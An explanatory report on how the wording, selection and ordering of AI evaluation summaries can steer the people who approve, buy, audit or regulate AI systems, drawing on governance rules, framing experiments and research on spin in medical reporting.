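# How evaluation summaries influence human reviewers' decisions about AI systems

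## Who reads evaluation summaries, and when a summary steers a decision

An evaluation summary is a short account of an AI system's test results, written for someone who must judge the system. To get these results, researchers give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others test for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how developers repeatedly test and fix a system before deciding whether to release it. Developers often publish some of the results in a "system card", a report released with a new model.

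A reviewer is a person who uses the summary to approve, restrict, buy, audit or reject a system. Few reviewers have time to read the thousands of test records behind a summary, so they depend on the writer's choices about which results to include, what to put first and whether to count successes or failures. Psychologists have known for decades that such choices can change people's judgements even when the facts are the same. How much they affect judgements of AI systems, and what anyone can do about it, matters to every organisation that approves these systems based on a few pages.

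### From the test run to the approval

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model will help people write malicious software. Testers send the model 1,000 requests, and the test software saves each request and its full response as a transcript. A grader, who may be a person or a second AI model, marks each transcript as "refused" or "complied". The model complied with 30 requests, a compliance rate of 3%.

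That score leaves out detail, since a reply with ten lines of useless code counts as much as working ransomware. The full report restores some of the detail by describing how the testers phrased the requests, how the grader marked the replies and whether the model's safety filters were on. The opening summary then condenses the report, perhaps to one sentence, and a release committee with several other risks on its agenda may read only that sentence before it votes.

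One remedy is to send some raw material along with the conclusions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, developers commit to giving the regulator at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a typical exchange looks like, but they are a poor way to find rare failures. In the malware example, the chance that five random transcripts include any of the 30 harmful replies is about 14%. The Code partly covers this gap, since developers must also supply any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and more random samples if the regulator asks.

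However, better wording in a summary cannot fix a weak test for the committee that relies on it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results hold outside the test setting.

### The reviewers and their decisions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group can approve deployment or request further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under an earlier version of the policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the technical team's regular reports to the advisory group were to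 include recommendations and a summary of the latest evidence. If OpenAI still does this, the people who make the final decision read advice based at least partly on a summary.

In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders) with a safety review before a model may advance to the next, so the same model comes up for decision more than once.

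Some of the people who read Anthropic's summaries are outside its management. The company publishes Risk Reports with its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one case in which a report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the board. This applies when the decision to proceed rests partly on an estimate of how much risk the model adds to what exists already. Since April 2026, under a revision to Anthropic's scaling policy, the Trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report and must receive regular briefings, which are themselves summaries.

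Elsewhere it is often hard to tell who the reviewer is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. Because the scores cover only written commitments, a company may have a better process than its policy describes, but outsiders cannot tell.

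Buyers have less access to the evidence. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, or a firm choosing a coding assistant, may have only the vendor's material and a system card to help it decide which product to buy and what staff may use it for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, and that readers can rarely tell from it whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

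Brundage and colleagues define the auditing of leading AI developers as rigorous third-party verification of the developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor decides whether those claims hold up, then writes summaries for others. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and some regulators get the full report, while everyone else gets a summarised or redacted one.

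SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra but that it received only four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, NPR reports.

The terms of publication matter as much as the timing. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader of the public report could therefore see a conclusion without its supporting evidence and have to rely on Apollo's account of how much the missing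 evidence matters.

### What the law requires developers to summarise

Regulators are the remaining group of reviewers. They decide whether a developer has met its obligations and whether to ask for more evidence. Two sets of rules now make summaries part of that work. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places duties on "large frontier developers", defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives an unofficial copy of the text. The EU Code has similar provisions for the most advanced models, but binds only its signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among them, and xAI for the safety chapter alone.

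| Document | Reader | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and other steps under the developer's safety policy |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
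| EU Model Report | The EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market | All relevant evaluation results, the methods, random samples and a detailed justification for accepting the risk |
| EU public version | The public | Only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk | High-level descriptions of the risk results and of the safeguards |

The AI Office receives the full report, with no redactions except those that national security law requires, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the internal-use assessments. Outsiders cannot check that summary because the legislature removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

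Even in Europe, the regulator may have to read the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable before seeing the evaluation results. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. That version must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results.

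Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies how to write the summary. SB 53 doesn't define "summary", and the Code's "high-level descriptions" could mean almost anything. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules help protect against lying and concealment but do much less about presentation. A developer that reports a 97% refusal rate and leaves readers to work out the other 3% has written nothing false and probably wouldn't be penalized.

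### Influence and steering

Summaries are meant to change reviewers' minds, so one that does is not necessarily flawed. If the summary of the malware test adds that all 30 harmful replies contained working ransomware, and the committee then withholds approval, the committee has responded to a relevant fact.

Steering is a change in a reviewer's decision caused by how results are presented and not by what they show. To detect it, one needs equivalent summaries: two summaries from which a careful reader could work out the same facts. Here is such a pair:

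- "Of 1,000 requests for malicious software, the model refused 970 and complied with the rest."
- "Of 1,000 requests for malicious software, the model complied with 30 and refused the rest."

A reader can work out either sentence from the other by subtraction. If a committee would approve the release after reading about the 970 but demand an extra safety filter after reading about the 30, the wording has steered its decision. This definition covers both deliberate and accidental steering, and it leaves open which decision was right.

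Two descriptions of a test result can seem equivalent when they aren't. "95% correct" and "5% wrong" match only if every answer is either correct or wrong. Many AI systems sometimes decline to answer, and then a reader of "95% correct" can't tell how much of the remaining 5% was errors and how much was abstentions. Even when two descriptions report the same result, reviewers may reasonably treat the choice of words as a hint about the writer's opinion, since a person who mentions the 30 failures probably thinks that 30 is a lot. That is a good reason to react to the wording when the writer is a trusted expert, but a weak one when the writer works for the company that wants the approval or chose the words without thought.

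A committee whose written rule is "hold the release if the model complies with more than 5% of requests" should reach the same decision from both sentences. Without such a rule, its members must decide for themselves whether 3% is a lot. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Policies like these leave much to a committee's judgment, so a summary's wording can sway its decision.

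### Framing, anchoring and selective emphasis

Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth distinguished risky-choice, attribute and goal framing in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998), though people often use "framing" for any slant in presentation.

Risky-choice framing concerns options that differ in how certain their outcomes are. For example, a company that receives 300 fraudulent invoices a month might choose between two detection systems. The first will certainly stop 100 of them. The second has a one-in-three chance of stopping all 300 and a two-in-three chance of stopping none. A summary could also describe the same systems by how many invoices get through. The first certainly lets through 200, while the second has a one-in-three chance of letting through none and a two-in-three chance of letting through all 300. People tend to prefer the sure option when they read about gains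 and the gamble when they read about losses.

Attribute framing is simpler because it describes one property of one thing in positive or negative terms, such as calling a medical chatbot 95% correct or 5% wrong. The reader faces no gamble and only rates the system, usually higher after the positive wording.

Goal framing describes the consequences of taking or not taking an action. For example, "If you run the extra security test, you may catch a flaw before release" and "If you skip the extra security test, you may miss a flaw before release" both recommend the test. Researchers compare such messages to learn which is more persuasive.

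A large framing effect on gambles is not evidence of a large effect on ratings. Most lines in an evaluation summary report a rate for a single system, so attribute framing is the closest match.

Anchoring occurs when a number or first impression shifts later judgements towards it. A committee that first reads that the previous model complied with 20% of malware requests may find a new model's rate of 3% reassuring, while one that first reads about a target of 1% may find it alarming. Both the 20% and the 1% are comparators, meaning an earlier model's result, a human score or a threshold with which a new result is compared. A comparator usually carries information, so reviewers can be right to let it influence them. A clean test for anchoring therefore gives reviewers the same numbers and changes only which comes first.

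Selective emphasis means giving some results prominence and putting others far back or leaving them out. If the 30 harmful replies move from the first page to page 40, a careful reader can still find them, so the two versions remain equivalent. A summary that omits the replies is no longer equivalent, and the fair comparison is then between the decision reviewers make from the summary and the one they would make from the full report. Reporting templates, which are standard lists of what to disclose, deal mainly with omission.

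### How direct the evidence is

Experiments on these effects vary in how closely they resemble an actual review. In the least realistic ones, lay participants judge an invented system. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people, randomly assign each a summary, and be fairly sure that the wording caused any difference between the groups. But the participants lose nothing if they approve a bad product, and they cannot request the full report or argue with a colleague.

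Studies of experts come closer to real AI review, because doctors choosing between treatments and scientists judging a paper from its abstract have training and make such decisions at work. But the findings may not carry over from their fields to AI. A surgeon has a feel for what a 10% death rate means, while few people have a comparable feel for a 3% compliance rate on malware requests. The wording may therefore matter more in AI summaries, though this is an untested guess. Experiments in which AI specialists judge an invented system avoid this problem, but the stakes are still artificial.

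Real decisions about AI systems would provide the most direct evidence of a summary's influence, but they are hard to study. Observing committees doesn't isolate the summary's effect, because when the summary changes from one model to the next, the results have usually changed too. Randomly assigning summaries is difficult when one committee makes one decision per model after a joint discussion. Researchers would have to give members different versions of the summary and record each person's vote before the discussion, or randomly assign the versions among many buyers of the same product.

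Small numbers would then limit what they could learn. With ten reviewers reading each version, a standard test would miss a rise in approval from 50% to 80% about seven times in ten. A null result, meaning the test found no clear difference, therefore does not by itself show that there is none.

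## Choosing which results to report and which to put first

A developer may run dozens of tests on a model and have two pages to report them. The writer's selection can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence in the summary is true.

### How true statements mislead

In the malware test described earlier, the model complied with 30 of 1,000 requests, or 3%. Suppose the testers had agreed beforehand to judge the model by its compliance rate, with a target of at most 1%. The model missed that target, but the share of its refusals that pointed users to legal ways of testing software rose from 40% to 70%. A summary that opens with this rise and leaves the compliance rate for the last paragraph makes the results look like progress, even though the model missed the target.

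The writer can also choose which version of the model to describe. If the model complies with 3% of requests when its safety filters are on and 40% when they are off, the 3% figure applies only until someone gets around the filters. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model can look less dangerous than it is when its developer publishes only the results with safeguards.

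An average can hide a subgroup with much worse results. Suppose 950 of the malware requests were in English and the model complied with 5 of them, while the other 50 were in Swahili and it complied with 25. The overall rate is still 3%, but people who ask in Swahili get malware half the time. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 "model cards", the documentation pages that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The results on these cards tended to be averages over whole test sets. Many cards had no results. While 74.3% described the model's training, only 15.4% had a section on evaluation and 17.4% had one on limitations.

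The writer can also drop a failed test. If the team ran five malware tests and the model did badly on one, a summary of the other four contains no false statement and no sign that a test is missing. A careful reviewer can find a compliance rate in the summary's last paragraph, or ask for the results by language, but has little reason to ask about a test the summary never mentions.

### Spin in medical research

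Medical researchers call this kind of reporting "spin" when it makes a result look more favourable than the planned analysis supports. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers normally name a primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge the treatment. If the treatment shows no clear benefit on that measure, they can stress a secondary outcome that looks better. They can also report that treated patients improved over time without comparing them with the untreated group. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, lists ten such techniques.

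Spin is common in some fields. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 heart-disease trials whose primary outcomes were not statistically significant and found spin in 57% of the abstracts. In 14% of the abstracts, the results section focused on a significant secondary outcome, and in 11% it focused on a significant subgroup result. These figures depend partly on who does the counting, because it can be hard to tell a misleading account from a balanced one, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out.

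Later summaries tend to repeat the spin in the first. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news with the same spin. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin had press releases that added any. If AI reports work the same way, the first summary of a test deserves the most scrutiny, because system cards and committee briefings will repeat any spin in it.

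Isabelle Boutron and colleagues ran a randomised trial, SPIIN, to test whether spin changes what readers believe, and published it as *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They chose published cancer trials with a non-significant primary outcome and spin in the abstract's conclusion. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half read a version that the researchers had rewritten without spin. The clinicians had experience running trials, publishing them or reviewing grant applications.

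Clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who read abstracts without spin. The 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true shift could be negligible or about twice the estimate. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, which suggests that they noticed a problem and still thought better of the treatment. They were more interested in reading the full article, which may help if they then do so. Spin made no clear difference to how important they thought the study was or whether they saw a need for another trial.

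Spin had a larger effect on patients and caregivers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues gave 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers one news story each about a drug study, with or without spin. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the average rating by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early non-randomised human trials and 2.3 for later randomised trials.

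These figures reflect more than the removal of spin, because the researchers also added warnings to the rewritten stories, for instance that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. Part of the difference may therefore be a sensible response to new facts. When several outlets had covered a study, the researchers picked the story with the most spin, so an ordinary story might have a smaller effect. Boutron and colleagues suggest that clinicians shifted less because they have more experience with research and because abstracts give them numbers to check. A hospital manager reading a vendor's brochure may have neither the experience nor the numbers.

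A Japanese trial found no such effect. Its 567 primary care physicians each read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion and rated the conclusion's validity from 0 to 10. The researchers added the primary outcome where an original abstract had failed to report it properly. With that outcome reported, the physicians judged the conclusions soundly whether or not they were overstated, according to Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*.

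Stating the primary result may protect readers from a slanted conclusion, but the trial could not test this because no group read an abstract without that result. Its participants also judged the validity of a conclusion, whereas those in SPIIN judged the benefit of a treatment. Only about 11% of the physicians invited to the trial responded, so the participants may have been unusually keen readers of research.

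In a later exploratory analysis of the same data, Tsujimoto and colleagues found that physicians who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of marking down an overstated conclusion. They were also more likely to mark down sound conclusions. Someone reviewing an AI system who distrusts every summary may likewise mark down sound conclusions along with overstated ones.

These trials all collected ratings, and none recorded a treatment decision. An earlier systematic review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, covered 35 reports and found only two on how spin affects readers. One was SPIIN, and the other compared published articles on antidepressants with reviews of the same trials by the US drug regulator, the FDA. That comparison can show that the articles were more favorable than the FDA's reviews, but not that they changed what any doctor prescribed.

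### One laboratory trial, three summaries

A trial of AI help in biology shows how much choice a summary writer has in selecting and ordering results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and no one taught them the techniques.

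The study had five tasks, and the primary outcome was completion of the three core ones: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table gives some of the results a writer could choose from. P is the chance that the group with language models would do at least this well relative to the group without them if the models made no difference.

| Result | With language models | Internet only | Status |
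|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Primary outcome, P = 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary outcome, P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Secondary outcome in a smaller group, P = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task | About 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Baseline | Analysis added after the trial |
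| Progress through 22 steps | Ahead at 21 | Baseline | Exploratory analysis |

A reassuring summary could say:

> In a randomised trial of 153 novices, those with access to leading language models completed the core laboratory work no more often than those with only the internet (5.2% compared with 6.6%).

This summary leads with the primary outcome, as good practice in medicine requires. But its percentages don't show how few people finished. Two more successes among the 77 people with models would have reversed the order. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.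 The summary also omits the signs that people with models got further before they failed.

An alarming summary could draw on the rest of the table:

> Language models made novices an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task in building a virus. Novices with the models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Among regular attenders, 80% of those with the models learned to grow human cells, compared with 63% of those without.

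This summary omits that the primary outcome showed no benefit. The 1.4 comes from an analysis that the researchers added because so few people had finished, and its interval includes no effect and some harm. Some of the leads at 21 of 22 steps could have carried over from earlier steps, because the same people went through the steps in order. The cell-culture figures leave out everyone who missed too many sessions. With all participants included, the gap shrinks from 17 points to 14 and is no longer statistically significant.

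A balanced version needs more words:

The primary result was inconclusive. Four of 77 novices with mid-2025 language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 with only the internet. So few finished that the researchers couldn't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate or cut it sharply. A later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with the models generally got further through the steps. The researchers caution against treating these results as a worst case, and newer models may help more.

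Even this leaves out facts that could matter to a reviewer. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the public versions might have helped less. On the other hand, participants often struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, a weakness that newer or more specialised systems may not share. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Another careful writer might also have replaced "inconclusive" with "no significant difference", which some readers would take to mean "safe".

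### Naming the primary result in advance

Hong and colleagues publicly registered the primary outcome of the laboratory trial before the participants began, so readers can tell it apart from the later analyses. They registered the full analysis plan later, but before they learned who had been in which group. An AI developer could do the same by writing down, before a test, which measure will count and what result would block a release. In the malware example, the record would show that the team had promised to judge the model by its compliance rate, so readers would notice if the summary opened with helpful refusals instead.

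Registered plans sometimes change, but a plan is of little use if the developer can edit it without disclosing the change. Hong and colleagues revised their threshold for successful virus production after the trial had ended, but before they knew the group assignments. They reported the revision, so readers can judge it.

Carrying this remedy over from medicine raises another problem. A drug company usually wants to show an effect, so having to report an unclear primary outcome first works against its interest. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to find none, so it can follow the rule by running a small test, finding no clear difference and reporting that first. Developers who name the primary outcome in advance therefore also need to commit to stating how large an effect the test could have detected.

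### Reporting templates

Templates aim to make omissions visible by asking every developer for the same information. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to say, among other things:

- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they settled this in advance
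- which safeguards were active during the test
- how the model did on average and at its best, over how many runs, and under alternative conditions
- how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether they disagreed about them

The question about safeguards applies directly to the developer that reports only the filtered version. If an answer would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report. They stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the quality of the tests or the developers' conclusions from them. They also describe a related proposal, Audit Cards, which covers the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources and access to data, and whether anyone independently reviewed the work.

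*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a much shorter form. The form lists the languages and input types tested, then each capability and safety score with its benchmark, metric and prompt style. It ends with the name of any outside assessor. Dhar and colleagues filled in the form for real models using the developers' published reports. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages and eleven capability results, but every safety and outside-assessment field reads "N.A".

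Those empty fields show a reviewer that results are missing, which a page of scores would hide, but not why they are missing. The developer may never have run a safety test, or may have run one and kept the result private. The form also wouldn't reveal one dropped test among several, because it has no blank row for a benchmark that the developer chose not to list.

Filling in forms also takes time, and developers often don't bother. Evaluation Cards, a separate project despite the similar name, instead gathers published results automatically. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what accompanied them:

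| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could someone rerun the test? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Who recorded the settings? | On the same 180 model–benchmark pairs, developers gave 0.0% of the basic settings and outside evaluators 16.6% |
| How complete was the documentation? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information |
| Did anyone else report a score? | 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had a single source |
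| Did different organisations agree? | Where their scores could be compared, 51.9% of cases differed by more than the 5% threshold |

The low median may reflect the platform's sources as much as the benchmarks' own documentation. The platform had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. The disagreement figure is based on only 181 comparisons, and its threshold ignores chance variation between runs. Still, reported scores can differ widely. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the mathematics test MATH-500, and a summary writer could cite any of the three.

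Reuel and colleagues trace a headline score through up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several, the single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and the scoring rule. For example, they trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH from the MATH family to the collection published by Artificial Analysis, then to MATH-500, its advanced-mathematics part and finally the scoring rule, accuracy. A reviewer can then see that the number describes one part of one version of the test. In the malware example, a reviewer could trace the 3% average to the Swahili requests if someone had published them as a separate group. The tracing also depends on software that matches names across sources, which identified benchmarks correctly 77.4% of the time in a check of 200.

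The platform shows the same records in two views. The research view lists each missing setting, how much scores differ, and which settings might explain the difference. The summary view, which is the default and is meant for regulators and other non-technical readers, gives these points in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also describes what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The summary view is easier to read, but it adds another round of selection. When two scores conflict, it shows policy readers a general caveat instead of the size of the gap. Reuel and colleagues developed the views from interviews with about a dozen practitioners, whose feedback was mostly positive, but did not test whether either view leads to better decisions.

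Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of good evaluation. A developer could fill in every field for a test that is far too easy. The platform gives no grades or pass marks, partly to discourage this, but they concede that they can't fully prevent it. Completeness is a tempting criterion for buyers because it is easy to count.

### Model cards and downloads

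In a field study, Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation changes what people do. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

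Downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the 16 models in the second batch, while the control group showed no significant change. But downloads rose by only 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, which got their cards a week earlier, compared with 2.4% for the controls. The often-quoted 29% therefore applies to fewer than half of the models. The average rise across all 42 was about 12%.

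Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving 2022 fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both batches, and the control models were exposed to it too. With so few models, a surge of interest in two or three of them could have produced much of the difference.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would be hard to attribute to the evaluation results, because the new cards also added instructions and background. People may have downloaded a model because they now understood how to use it. The study also compared detailed cards with almost nothing, so it did not test whether putting the limitations first rather than last would change people's choices.

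## Stating success and failure rates

A writer can describe the same result as "5% wrong" or "95% correct". "5% wrong" sounds worse, and psychologists have been measuring the effect of such wording, known as attribute framing, for about forty years.

### Beef, operations and jobs

In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". People rated the "75% lean" beef more favourably, but the difference shrank when they tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth suggest that people average the label with their own experience, so the label counts for less once they have tried the product. A reviewer who tries an AI system or reads some of its transcripts may likewise pay less attention to the summary's wording, though a finding about beef may not carry over to AI systems.

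*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes similar findings from medicine. In one experiment, people rated a treatment as more effective, and were more willing to recommend it, when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than when they read that it had a "50% failure rate", although the two rates are equivalent. In research going back to McNeil and colleagues in 1982, doctors were also more likely to choose surgery after reading survival rates than after reading mortality rates. Because surgery is risky, these choices may partly reflect risky-choice framing.

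Sánchez Olszewski (2024) reports the same pattern among job seekers in *Designing Human-AI Systems*. Candidates who read that 85% of employees were satisfied with a job expected more from it and were more willing to accept an offer than candidates who read that 15% were dissatisfied.

### Choosing among three AI systems

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, studied a choice closer to a purchasing decision. They recruited 468 people online and asked them to act as a "deployer", the EU AI Act's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Each participant chose a system for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The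 more accurate systems were less transparent, meaning it was harder to understand how they reached their results.

| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% accuracy rate | 25% error rate | Full |
| B | 85% accuracy rate | 15% error rate | Partial |
| C | 95% accuracy rate | 5% error rate | None |

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one wording and used it for all three systems. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error rates to make people think about losses and so choose a more accurate system.

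People who read accuracy rates were slightly less likely to prefer a more accurate system than people who read error rates, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.58 to 1.14, p = .226). If half of the people who read error rates had picked the most accurate system, this odds ratio would mean that about 45% of those who read accuracy rates did so, with an interval from 37% to 53%. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate effect. The system's purpose mattered more. People choosing a system for medicine had nearly twice the odds of preferring accuracy as people choosing one for hiring or credit.

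The wording had a clearer effect on how participants rated the system they had chosen. On scales from 1 to 5, the accuracy wording raised trust by 0.18 points and, after adjusting for which system people had chosen, perceived competence by 0.17 points. Each increase is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between people. Wording explained only about 1% of the variation in trust.

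Higher ratings don't count as steering if the decision stays the same, but they could matter later if buyers who trust a system more check its work less often.

The design may explain why the ratings changed but the choices didn't clearly change. Participants could rank the three systems equally well from success rates or failure rates, since a system that succeeds 95% of the time is better than one that fails 15% of the time in either format. A committee deciding whether to approve a single system can't rely on such a ranking, so the wording might matter more there.

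The participants were also not professional buyers, who would have more information, time and responsibility for the outcome. The researchers excluded 50 people who could not correctly recall either the system's purpose or whether they had read accuracy or error rates, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. The researchers also told half the participants that they might have to justify their choice, but the apparent effect of this depended on which participants were included in the analysis.

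### Judging candidates with an AI's help

Sánchez Olszewski tested wording on a series of smaller decisions, asking 749 people to play recruiters and decide whether to invite each of 15 business students to an interview. They saw each student's grades, work experience and an AI's prediction. One group read predictions such as "80% probability of success", another read "20% probability of failure", and a third saw both figures in a table. These percentages were each candidate's predicted chance of success or failure, not how often the AI was right.

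People who read success rates agreed with the AI 1.2 percentage points more often than people who saw the table, and people who read failure rates agreed 1.0 points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .395 and p = .49). Sánchez Olszewski did not directly test the 2.2-point difference between the two wordings. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 5 points for it, so a large effect on agreement is unlikely. About half of the participants failed at least one of two attention checks, but the difference between the wordings was smaller among those who passed both.

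However, agreement with the AI may be the wrong measure. Participants counted as agreeing if they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or turned down one with a lower chance. If the success wording made recruiters more willing to invite candidates in general, they would agree with the AI more often about strong candidates and less often about weak ones. These changes would partly cancel out, even though recruiters invited more candidates.

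Sánchez Olszewski suspects that the grades and work experience drew attention away from the wording. In one earlier study that found a framing effect, participants rated basketball players knowing only the percentage of shots each player had made or missed. This explanation fits the beef experiment, where tasting the product weakened the label's effect. It also suggests that a one-line summary leaves reviewers more exposed to framing than a page with several results, though Sánchez Olszewski did not vary how much information people had.

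Earlier research on framing and computerised advice is mixed. Sánchez Olszewski describes a 1998 experiment by Brown and Jones in which the framing of a business scenario did not change how much people relied on a decision aid. In a 2012 study by Huerta and colleagues, the framing of an automated report affected whether Mexican participants intended to investigate possible fraud, but did not affect American participants' intentions.

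### Leaving the rate out

Other researchers have described the AI's own accuracy as either a success rate or a failure rate and measured whether people follow its advice. Vicente and Matute report that Lacson and colleagues (2005) asked people to spot a signal letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid. Describing the aid as 80% correct rather than 20% incorrect changed how people used it. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono in which people accepted more advice from an aid described as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than from one described as "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

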